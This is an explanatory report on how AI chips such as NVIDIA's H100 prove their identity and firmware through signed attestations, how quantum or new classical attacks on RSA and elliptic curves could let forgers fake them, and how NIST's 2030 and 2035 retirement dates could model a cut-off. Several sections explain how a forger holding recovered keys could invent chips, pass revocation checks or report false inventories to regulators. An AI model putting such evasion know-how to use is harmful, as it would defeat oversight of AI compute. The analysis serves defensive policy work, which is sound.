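# Mandated deadlines for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography as models for sunsetting AI chip attestations

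## What does an AI chip attestation prove, and how could it be forged?

An AI chip attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, firmware and settings, signed by the chip itself. A remote party or service, called the verifier, checks the statement and decides whether to accept it. This lets someone confirm, without visiting a data centre, that a machine there contains a genuine chip of a known model, running firmware that the manufacturer approved. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opened attestation to early users of its H100 processor in July 2023.

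The signatures behind these statements use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. Websites, banks and armies depend on the same family of algorithms, and some authorities have responded to weak cryptography by setting a date after which they no longer accept it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a timetable for retiring RSA and elliptic curves, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) has a schedule for systems that handle national-security information. In the 2010s, browser makers stopped accepting website certificates that relied on SHA-1, a hash function whose security was failing. Whether a similar deadline would suit AI chip attestations depends first on what an attestation contains and which parts a forger would attack.

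Attestations today mostly serve customers of confidential computing, which prevents a cloud provider's staff and software from reading the data that a customer processes on the provider's machines. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the motives as privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR, the value of trained models, and governments' wish for AI capacity of their own. According to Red Hat (2026), the feature works on NVIDIA's Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and on Blackwell, with Rubin to follow. Under some policy proposals, a regulator could use the same mechanism to verify a chip's identity, its rough location, or the kind of work it has done, and some proposed laws would make such proofs compulsory. This would change who has a reason to cheat, because a cloud customer checks a chip to guard against the cloud provider, while a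 regulator would be checking on the chip's owner, who has physical access to the hardware and may have a state's support.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 384 bits long for SHA-384. Changing one character of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-384 hash. A verifier that has the hash of approved firmware can therefore recognise that firmware without a copy of it.

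A digital signature scheme uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on the hash of a message. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the message. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that computing the private key from the public key takes an impractical amount of computation.

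RSA's security assumes that factoring large numbers is hard. The public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. The signer raises the padded hash h to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after division by N. The verifier raises that remainder to a public power e, divides by N again, and gets h as the remainder. Anyone who can factor N can work out d and forge signatures.

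Elliptic-curve signatures, usually ECDSA, rely on arithmetic with the points of a curve. Adding two points on the curve gives another point on it, so adding up d copies of a fixed starting point G gives a point Q = dG. The number d is the private key and Q is the public key. Computing Q from d takes a few hundred additions, but recovering d from Q on a 384-bit curve would take an ordinary computer about 2^192 steps by the best known method, which is infeasible. To sign a hash h, the signer picks a fresh random number k, takes r as the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes s = (h + rd)/k, with all arithmetic modulo the number of points that G generates. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier computes (h/s)G + (r/s)Q, which equals kG if the signer used the right d, and compares that point's horizontal coordinate with r.

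Post-quantum algorithms rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on either an ordinary or a quantum computer. In ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, the private key consists of two vectors with small entries, s₁ and s₂, and the public key is a matrix A together with t = As₁ + s₂. Finding s₁ and s₂ from A and t is a hard lattice problem. Some other schemes build signatures from hash functions alone. Post-quantum signatures are larger than elliptic-curve ones. An ML-DSA signature at the highest strength takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for an ECDSA signature on a 384-bit curve.

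A public key doesn't identify its holder, so the verifier also needs a certificate, which contains the key and a description of the holder, both signed by an authority. To check the signature, the verifier needs the authority's public key, which may come in a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key that the verifier already stores and trusts without further proof. Engineers call this series a certificate chain.

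### How an H100 attests

NVIDIA leaves much of its attestation procedure undocumented, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed it. They ran an H100 with confidential computing on, intercepted calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation toolkit, and extracted the reports and certificate chains (Gu, Valdez et al., *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, MLSys 2026).

The procedure starts in the factory. NVIDIA burns a private key, different for every chip, into fuses on the silicon that nobody can rewrite. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, adds that NVIDIA keeps the public half and destroys all other copies of the private half. This fused key is the device identity key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for it. The rest happens when a customer wants to use the chip:

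1. The chip boots from read-only code, which loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware. The chip mixes its fused secret with measurements (hashes) of that firmware to derive a further key pair, the attestation key, and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for it.
2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. In the researchers' set-up it runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, an isolated virtual computer whose memory the host cannot read.
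3. The verifier checks the signatures up the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits that it has never used before. The chip returns a report that contains the nonce and carries a signature by the attestation key. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
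5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks the signature and certificate chain on that file too, and compares. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the customer can switch the chip to "ready" and start work.

The five certificates fit together as follows.

| Certificate | Whose public key it contains | Which key signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
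|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | the chip's attestation key | device identity key | the chip |
| Device identity | the chip's fused key | provisioner key | the chip |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's provisioning authority | model key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's authority for the chip model | root key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root key | root key (it signs itself) | the verifier's own stored copy |

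The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own, so a tampered driver cannot introduce a false root.

Customers can also have NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service check reports and return a signed verdict. According to Nertney, the service guards against replayed reports by storing each nonce for 24 hours and rejecting a second request with the same nonce for the same chip. Even Intel's rival verification service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service instead of checking it on its own.

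Nertney and an NVIDIA developer post both describe the H100's device key as "ECC-384", which specifies the key's type and size but not the exact curve. For NVIDIA's networking devices, NVIDIA (2025) lists the hash SHA-384 and the curve NIST P-384. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, also reproduces an NVIDIA networking certificate with an ECDSA signature over a SHA-384 hash. The H100 very probably uses the same combination. Even if it does not, the quantum attack works on any standard curve of that size.

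A report that passes all five steps shows that a holder of an NVIDIA-certified key produced it after the verifier asked for it, and that the measured firmware and settings match NVIDIA's reference values. The chip itself already refuses to boot unsigned firmware, but *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that old firmware with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, and that only attestation lets an outsider see which version is running.

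*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of H100s on Google's cloud by the security firm CENSUS, found that the GPU's report covers the firmware but not the driver that loads it. A malicious driver could interfere with the secure connection, so the customer has to verify the driver by attesting the CPU side as well. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verifiers produce, also doesn't include location or past workloads. The policy proposals would need new content in the report, under the same signatures.

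### What a quantum computer would recover

Without a quantum computer, a forger has to get a private key some other way. The forger could open the chip and probe it, but NVIDIA's packaging is dense, and Gu and colleagues think an attempt would probably ruin the silicon. The forger could also steal NVIDIA's own signing keys or get NVIDIA to cooperate. CENSUS noted that Intel has a comparable power, because it can derive the keys that certify its processors' attestation keys and could therefore re-sign a tampered statement without breaking the chain.

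A forger with a quantum computer can forge an attestation from the public key alone, without physical access to the chip. The chip returns its certificates, which contain public keys, to anyone who requests an attestation through the driver, and the higher-level certificates come with NVIDIA's software.

The mathematician Peter Shor published the method in 1994. In the elliptic-curve case, the attacker knows G and Q and wants d. Since Q = dG, the function f(a, b) = aG + bQ equals (a + bd)G, so lowering a by d and raising b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. The function therefore repeats in a regular pattern whose spacing depends on d. An ordinary computer would need an astronomical number of evaluations to detect the repetition. A quantum computer evaluates f on a superposition of all pairs (a, b), applies the quantum Fourier transform, and measures the result to get numbers that depend on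 the spacing. An ordinary computer then calculates d from those numbers. The method breaks RSA in much the same way. The successive powers of a number modulo N also repeat, and the length of the repeat can be used to find the factors of N.

An attacker who has the chip's private key d can forge a report on a laptop. The attacker writes a report containing the measurements the verifier expects, inserts the verifier's nonce, and signs the report's hash with standard ECDSA. The signature is as valid as one from the chip because it is made with the same key.

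Even with a quantum computer, nobody could build malicious firmware that has the same hash as approved firmware, because the best known quantum attack only reduces the number of guesses needed from about 2^384 to about 2^192 for SHA-384. But a forger with the private key doesn't need matching firmware, because they can copy the approved hash into a false report and sign it.

### One chip or every chip

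The forger's gain depends on which private key the quantum computer recovers. The attestation key is the least useful because it lets the forger impersonate only one chip. The verifier also compares a firmware identifier in the attestation certificate with the report, so the forger can claim only one firmware version, though they could still lie about settings. Nertney describes the chip as regenerating the attestation key deterministically at every full reset, and the firmware measurements are an input, so the key should stay the same until the firmware changes. A firmware update would end the impersonation, at least until the attacker used the quantum computer again to recover the new key.

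The fused device identity key is more useful to a forger. Anyone who has it can sign attestation certificates for keys they generated, with any firmware identifier, and a program on an ordinary computer can then impersonate that GPU. A firmware update can't fix this, because nobody can rewrite the fuses. NVIDIA could revoke the chip's certificate, but that would also shut out the genuine chip. The key can impersonate only that one GPU, and a verifier might flag it if the same chip appeared to attest from two places at once.

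A forger who has the provisioner, model or root key can create identities for chips that don't exist. The forger generates a new key pair, writes a device identity certificate for an H100 that was never made, and signs it. Forging ten thousand of these takes little more work than forging one. Under an export-control scheme that counted chips by their attestations, an owner could report a complete and compliant inventory while the real chips were somewhere else or being used for something else.

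The online revocation check is weak protection against such forgery. The standard protocol identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so a forger with the provisioner key could reuse the serial number of a real chip in good standing and get the answer "good". Revoking the provisioner certificate would stop the forgeries, but it would also keep every genuine chip certified under it from attesting. No higher authority can revoke the root key, so each verifier would have to delete its stored copy, and no H100 whose chain ends in that root could then attest. In an emergency, this would amount to an acceptance cut-off, a date after which verifiers reject the old signatures, without notice.

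If NVIDIA uses the same curve at every level, recovering the root key with a quantum computer should also take no more computation than recovering the key of one chip. A manufacturer can protect a root key from theft far better than the keys in chips scattered across other people's buildings, but that protection doesn't stop a quantum attack, which needs only the public key. An attacker with time for only one computation would therefore target a key near the top of the chain.

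A registry of device keys would make forgery harder. NVIDIA keeps the public key of each device it makes, so it could in principle let verifiers check whether a device key belongs to a chip that left the factory. Invented chips would fail this check, provided the attacker could not forge the signature on the registry's answer. The attacker would then have to recover the keys of real chips one at a time. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists no such lookup.

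A cut-off would also have to cover more than the report and its chain. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a boot process in which an NVIDIA GPU authenticates its firmware with a SHA-384 hash and a 3,072-bit RSA signature. A forger who recovered that RSA key could make a genuine chip boot malicious firmware. The measurements should then reveal the change, but only if the verifier can still trust the signatures on the report and on NVIDIA's file of reference values. CENSUS found that Intel's processors also sign their attestations with an elliptic-curve key. A customer who switched only the GPU's report to a post-quantum algorithm would still rely on other quantum-vulnerable signatures when deciding whether to trust the system.

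### Forged signatures and decrypted recordings

Quantum computers threaten encryption on a different timescale, and the H100 has both problems. When a session starts, the driver and the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each sends a public value across the connection, and both compute the same secret from what they receive. They use that secret to derive the keys that encrypt all later traffic between CPU and GPU. NVIDIA assumes that an adversary can listen in on this connection. An eavesdropper who records the exchange and the traffic in 2026 can recover the secret with a quantum computer years later and read everything. The attacker would not have to break the 256-bit AES encryption that protects the traffic, because they would have its key. Nothing the customer does after the recording can protect that data, so medical records or model weights that must stay secret until 2045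 need a post-quantum key exchange when they are sent.

Signatures leave no such backlog, because a verifier picks a nonce and decides whether to accept the attestation within moments. Someone who learns to forge attestations in 2040 cannot fool a check made in 2026. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a post about Blackwell chips, describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, after which the customer releases secrets such as the keys that decrypt a model. If the algorithm is sound at that moment, the customer releases the secrets to the right machine. A deadline for rejecting elliptic-curve attestations can therefore give full protection against forged reports if it falls before anyone can forge them, even if only shortly before, whereas the same deadline would come far too late to protect recorded traffic.

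Attestations kept as evidence are an exception. A regulator might archive signed reports to show, years later, where a chip was in 2027. Once forgery is possible, no one could tell from the signature alone whether a report was written in 2027 or forged in 2040 and backdated. The archive would need other proof of age, such as a post-quantum timestamp added while the old signature was still secure.

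An H100 keeps the same fused device identity key for as long as it runs. Blackwell chips also have a private signing key fused at manufacture, according to NVIDIA's post on that generation. Unless such chips can switch to new keys while in use, each additional chip sold with an elliptic-curve identity adds to the hardware that a cut-off date for accepting elliptic-curve attestations would exclude.

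## How soon could RSA and elliptic-curve signatures be forged?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly computed a properly generated private key from its public key at commonly used key sizes. A forger could do so with a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, or with a better attack that runs on ordinary computers. Published estimates of how large the quantum computer must be have fallen steeply since 2019, but no such machine exists. A better attack on ordinary hardware seemed remote until 2 December 2026, when the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use.

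### The size of the quantum computer

Good quantum hardware makes an error roughly once in a thousand operations, while breaking a key takes millions or billions of operations. Engineers plan to handle these errors by spreading each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correcting errors continually. Most of the machine would therefore be devoted to error correction, and better error-correcting codes or more efficient arithmetic could shrink it without any advance in hardware.

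| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Type of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | superconducting |
| Google Quantum AI, 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | minutes | superconducting |
| Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | a few days | neutral atoms |

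In 2025, Google researcher Craig Gidney kept the hardware assumptions from his 2019 estimate with Martin Ekerå: a flat grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, and a round of error correction every microsecond. He reduced the number of qubits needed twentyfold by doing the arithmetic in small pieces that reuse the same qubits, packing idle qubits more densely, and preparing the most resource-intensive quantum gates more efficiently. The computation would take longer as a result.

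Elliptic curves are an easier target than RSA because their keys are shorter. Gidney's RSA-2048 attack uses about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the operation that accounts for most of the running time. Google's quantum team estimated that breaking a 256-bit curve would take fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. It withheld the circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that the circuit exists without learning how to build it.

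The estimate from Oratomic, a quantum computing start-up, assumes a different kind of machine, which holds single atoms in laser beams and can move them around. Distant qubits can then interact, which allows error-correcting codes that need far fewer physical qubits, but each round of correction takes about a thousand times longer. Oratomic's researchers thought that as few as 10,000 atoms could suffice if the attacker accepted a slower run, and that breaking RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times longer than breaking the curve.

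NVIDIA's H100 very probably uses a 384-bit curve, which these 2026 estimates don't cover. Microsoft researchers compared 256-bit and 384-bit curves in 2017, using an older, less efficient circuit. The 384-bit curve needed about 1.5 times as many logical qubits (3,484 against 2,330) and 3.6 times as many Toffoli gates. If those ratios still hold, Google's machine would need perhaps three-quarters of a million physical qubits and would have to run several times longer. The larger curve would delay a quantum attacker very little, although it multiplies an ordinary attacker's work by 2^64.

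### Hardware and expert forecasts

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, had 105 qubits. Its designers used nearly all of them to store one logical qubit, and showed that the error rate roughly halved each time they enlarged the code by a step. All these estimates rely on this behaviour, but storing one logical qubit is much easier than computing with a thousand. In 2025 physicists at Caltech trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, close to Oratomic's minimum, but did not run an error-corrected computation on them.

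The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks experts when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. In its 2024 survey, 32 experts gave an average probability of between 19% and 34% that this would happen within ten years, depending on how one interprets the probability ranges they chose from. They answered before Gidney cut the estimated resources needed to break RSA-2048 and before either of the 2026 papers on elliptic curves, so their figures are probably now too low.

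The estimates have already changed companies' plans. In April 2026 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, responded to the Google and Oratomic papers by setting 2029 as its target for full post-quantum security, including signatures (Cloudflare, 2026). Google had already chosen the same year. Cloudflare warned that moving signatures could take years, according to The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026). A company can often update encryption centrally, but changing signatures involves outside vendors, old systems and users' devices.

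### Records on ordinary computers

In 2026 researchers factored two numbers that RSA Laboratories had published as challenges. The first, RSA-260, has 862 bits. Sixteen days later they factored the second, RSA-896, which has 896 bits, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The previous record, from 2020, was 829 bits.

These numbers are much smaller than the keys in use. The number field sieve, the best published factoring method, factors a number N in time that grows roughly as exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)). By that formula, RSA-896 was about seven times as much work as the 2020 record. RSA-2048 would take some 30 billion times as much work as RSA-896, and a 3,072-bit key, the size that NVIDIA GPUs use to authenticate firmware, would take about 10^17 times as much. More computers and better software won't make up that difference. A new algorithm could, and factoring records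 on small numbers can't show that no such algorithm exists.

### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December, NSA (2026) urged owners, operators and vendors of national-security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, because frontier AI companies had reported new findings to the government that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the call came a month before a deadline in the agency's CNSA 2.0 schedule.

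NSA warned in particular that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and code on which a device's other checks depend) may be difficult to update during the device's life. Buyers who accept equipment without post-quantum protection could later have to replace it. This warning closely fits a GPU with an elliptic-curve key in its fuses.

The same day, NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said in a calmer joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and its counterparts on other companies' sites. They called for migration to NIST's post-quantum standards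 as soon as possible but gave no technical details.

The Register reported that British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists and saw no immediate threat (excerpted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Neither government has named the affected algorithm or published what resources an attack would require.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed, and he told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He soon retreated to advising people to follow NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

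### The case that 256-bit curves are weaker

Outside cryptographers have tried to infer the discovery from the advice. In the most detailed attempt, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda reasoned that there has been no news about quantum hardware, and a quantum algorithm alone would not threaten systems in use, so the discovery is probably an attack for ordinary computers.

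Valsorda then looked at which algorithms NSA told operators to search for. The list includes every ECDSA curve except P-384 and P-521, so it covers P-256, the most common 256-bit curve. It also includes EdDSA, which mostly uses another 256-bit curve, and pairing-based schemes, whose groups are usually about that size. It does not include RSA. For root keys that cannot yet move to post-quantum algorithms, NSA recommended 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as the base size.

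There is an innocent explanation for this pattern. NSA dropped P-256 from its approved suite about a decade ago, so a routine search for unapproved algorithms would find the curve anyway. Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, made this objection on the day of the notice. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) added that NSA usually approves one algorithm of each kind, so leaving another out does not imply that it is insecure.

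Google's response is harder to explain as routine. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Chrome's security team announced that the browser intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Google gave 102 days' notice and strongly encouraged sites to replace their own P-256 keys too. It would be odd for Google to impose that much work at such short notice just because the curve had fallen out of favour.

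Also on 3 December, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 "was broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use the word for any attack that takes less work than expected, even an impractical one. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was still treating the reports as rumours on 5 December. The most likely explanation for the evidence is a serious weakness in 256-bit curves, but this is still an inference backed by one anonymous source. There is less evidence about RSA, though Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cited the Financial Times for the claim that the discovery does not affect it.

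The size of the curve now matters a good deal for AI chips. The H100 probably uses P-384, and 3,072-bit RSA protects GPU firmware. These are the two stopgaps that NSA recommended. The processor beside the GPU may be more vulnerable, because Intel's attestation format for confidential computing uses ECDSA on P-256. A customer who checks both chips, as CENSUS found necessary, may therefore be relying on P-256 for half of the evidence.

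P-384 could still be affected. Suppose, for illustration, that the new attack reduces the work of breaking any curve to its square root. Breaking P-256 would then take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. Breaking P-384 would take 2^96 steps instead of 2^192, which is out of reach but leaves a much smaller safety margin against further improvements to the attack. If the attack depends on some special feature of P-256, P-384 might be unaffected.

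The risk to each key also depends on what an attacker would need besides the public key, a question raised in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). If the attack requires many signatures from one key, a chip's attestation key would be the most exposed, because it signs a new report whenever a verifier requests one. A manufacturer's root key would be much safer because it signs very few certificates. If the attack instead relies on a huge table computed once for a whole curve, every key on that curve, including the root, would then take little computation to break.

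On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), the company plans to be ready to issue a new kind of website certificate by the end of March 2027 and to finish the upgrade by the end of that year. About 73% of connections from human users to its network already use post-quantum key exchange, but they still rely on older signatures to prove a website's identity.

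### Doubts about the replacements

Post-quantum algorithms are younger than RSA and elliptic curves, and AI has already helped to eliminate one. HAWK was a signature scheme in the third round of a NIST competition for additional post-quantum standards. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that its researchers had found with the Claude Mythos Preview model. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

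The attack roughly halves the block size needed for lattice reduction, the standard way of searching a lattice for a secret key. The number of steps grows exponentially with block size, so halving the block size reduces it to roughly its square root. A search that would otherwise take 2^128 steps would take about 2^64.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its security rests on a different problem from ML-DSA's. Cryptography Engineering (2026) notes that the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising. The attack is still a warning to anyone choosing an algorithm for hardware, because HAWK had survived two years of expert review.

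On 30 November, Anthropic published quantum attacks that bear more closely on ML-DSA, because they target the structured lattice problems behind the main post-quantum standards. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic" because they outperform earlier methods on large enough problems but are impractical at any size that people use. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explained that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's systems, but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". It had shared them beforehand with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers.

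It is unclear whether the agencies had this work in mind two days later. Matishak and Martin observed that NSA had referred to several companies and left its lattice-based recommendations unchanged. Valsorda found the result reassuring, since it suggests that AI companies are attacking ML-DSA and that this is the best they have found. But the lack of a published attack is less reassuring if companies stop looking or keep what they find to themselves. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including lattice problems.

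Signatures built only from hash functions avoid lattices. Their security depends on the hash function, which any practical signature scheme needs anyway. But they are large. At the highest strength, a signature in SLH-DSA, NIST's general-purpose hash-based standard, takes at least 29,792 bytes, more than six times as many as one in ML-DSA. A manufacturer that fuses only an ML-DSA identity into its next chips would save that space, but if someone later broke ML-DSA, those chips would be as hard to fix as an H100 with a broken elliptic-curve key.

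## What does NIST's timetable retire in 2030 and 2035?

From 1 January 2031, US federal agencies that still use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures will do so at their own risk. From 1 January 2036, NIST's standards will no longer allow those signatures. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as IR 8547 on 27 October 2026, sets out this timetable. A November 2024 draft was more lenient on P-384, the curve that an H100 very probably uses, so summaries based on that draft are now wrong about AI chips.

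### The four statuses

NIST assigns a status to each algorithm and key length in SP 800-131A. The draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) repeats the four status definitions from that document. The right-hand column below applies them to attestation.

| Status | NIST's meaning | For a chip's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Agencies may use the algorithm if they follow NIST's guidance. | A verifier may rely on it. |
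| Deprecated | Agencies may use it, but it carries some security risk, and the data owner must decide whether to continue. | Whoever relies on the attestation decides whether to keep accepting it. |
| Disallowed | Agencies may no longer use it for the stated purpose. | A verifier may not rely on a new signature. |
| Legacy use | Agencies may use it only on information that already has its protection, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature. | A verifier may check an archived report but not a fresh one. |

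Deprecation lets the party that a forgery would harm decide whether to keep accepting the old signatures. In cloud computing, that party is the customer, who also checks the chip. Under an export-control scheme, it would be the regulator. The chip's owner would be harmed if the regulator refused the old signatures, and would probably press for them to remain valid as long as possible.

Moody and colleagues mentioned "controlled legacy use" of the old algorithms in their introduction to the draft, but gave no signature algorithm that status in their table. They left more detailed schedules to a future revision of SP 800-131A. Legacy use would not help a chip that still has to attest after the cut-off, because every new report needs a new signature. It could cover a regulator's archive of reports from earlier years, provided that the archive also held proof of their age.

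### Which keys the dates cover

NIST traditionally sorts algorithms by security strength. An algorithm has 128 bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2^128 operations on ordinary computers. The draft used this scale to divide signature algorithms into five rows, which NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, reproduced in full. The final report dropped this distinction and deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every key size that NIST approves, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

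| Algorithm | Strength | Examples | Draft, 2024 | Final report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 112 bits | P-224 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| ECDSA | 128 bits or more | P-256, P-384, P-521 | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| EdDSA | 128 bits or more | Ed25519, Ed448 | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
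| RSA | 112 bits | 2,048-bit keys | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| RSA | 128 bits or more | 3,072-bit keys and longer | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

Some readers overlooked the distinction while it still applied. In *Root Causes 447*, a podcast from the certificate company Sectigo, Callan and Soroko (2024) said the draft would deprecate both RSA-2048 and 256-bit elliptic curves by 2030. They were right about RSA-2048, which has 112 bits of strength. But P-256 has 128 bits, as a slide by NIST's Regenscheid (2026) confirms, so the draft would have left it fully approved until the end of 2035. Their description does fit the final report.

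The draft's 2030 date came from an older plan concerned with attacks by ordinary computers. In its long-term guidance on key lengths, NIST had projected that it would disallow public-key algorithms with 112-bit security from 1 January 2031, when it expected that strength to become too low. The draft softened this to deprecation because agencies would be moving to post-quantum algorithms in the same years. Under the old plan, an agency using RSA-2048 might have had to move to RSA-3072 by 2031 and then replace that by 2035. Two migrations in five years would be expensive in software and much more so in hardware, where each might mean buying new equipment.

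The final report keeps this concession for the weakest keys and gives the stronger ones an earlier warning. That fits the quantum threat better, because a longer key would barely delay a quantum attacker.

The change affects AI chips. An H100 probably attests with P-384, NVIDIA GPUs check firmware with 3,072-bit RSA, and Intel's processors sign their attestations with P-256. All of these fall in the rows for 128 bits of security or more, which the draft would have left fully acceptable until the end of 2035. The final report deprecates them five years earlier. An AI chip sold at the start of 2029 with an elliptic-curve identity would be two years old when its signatures became deprecated and seven when NIST disallowed them.

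In the draft, Moody and colleagues did not expect the move to post-quantum cryptography to require replacing NIST's standards for hash functions or symmetric encryption such as AES. They planned to disallow only the few symmetric algorithms with 112 bits of strength, and to do so in 2030. A chip that measures its firmware with SHA-384 for an attestation report could therefore keep doing so and change only how it signs the report.

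The possible weakness in 256-bit curves could change this classification, because NIST's strength ratings depend on the best known attack. If the undisclosed discovery has reduced the work of breaking P-256 to below 2^112 steps, the curve no longer meets even the lowest strength in the table, and waiting until 2031 to deprecate it would make little sense.

### Dates that NIST has moved before

NIST has changed its retirement dates in both directions. In 2005 its guidance allowed algorithms with 80 bits of strength, including 1,024-bit RSA, until the end of 2010. When that date arrived, NIST let agencies keep signing with such keys through 2013 as a deprecated practice, and disallowed new signatures after that. It gave the same extension to signing with the hash function SHA-1. Agencies could still check signatures made with either under legacy use. In 2022 NIST set a deadline of the end of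 2030 for phasing out SHA-1's remaining uses, long after browsers had stopped accepting it in website certificates.

NIST moved its deadline for Triple DES, an old encryption algorithm, to an earlier date. Its 2005 guidance would have allowed the three-key version until 2030. In 2016 researchers showed that an attacker could recover data from very long sessions encrypted with Triple DES, and in 2019 NIST decided to disallow encryption with it after 2023.

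A published NIST date is a forecast that can change with product readiness and new attacks. Pressure for an earlier date is growing. On 3 December 2026, NIST (2026) called on organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said that rapid advances in AI made it urgent to re-evaluate projections. It had assessed Anthropic's recent results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

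Moving a deadline earlier causes far more trouble for hardware than for software, because the owner of an AI chip can't replace the key in its fuses, while a website operator can install a new certificate in an afternoon. A manufacturer that designs a chip to be compliant until the last day of 2035 is assuming that NIST won't make that deadline earlier.

NIST can set an earlier date for one use without changing the general timetable. The draft allowed for separate guidelines for particular applications, with earlier dates where a quantum computer would do special damage and post-quantum products were available. NIST expected these guidelines to deal with key exchange first. It could also write one for AI chips, but it would first have to decide that forged attestations do enough harm to justify it.

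### Why signatures may wait

The draft argued that authentication can migrate later than encryption because it only has to be secure at the moment of the check. Moody and colleagues concluded that systems could keep authenticating with quantum-vulnerable algorithms until a quantum computer able to break them became available. Agencies would then have to disable this use of the algorithms.

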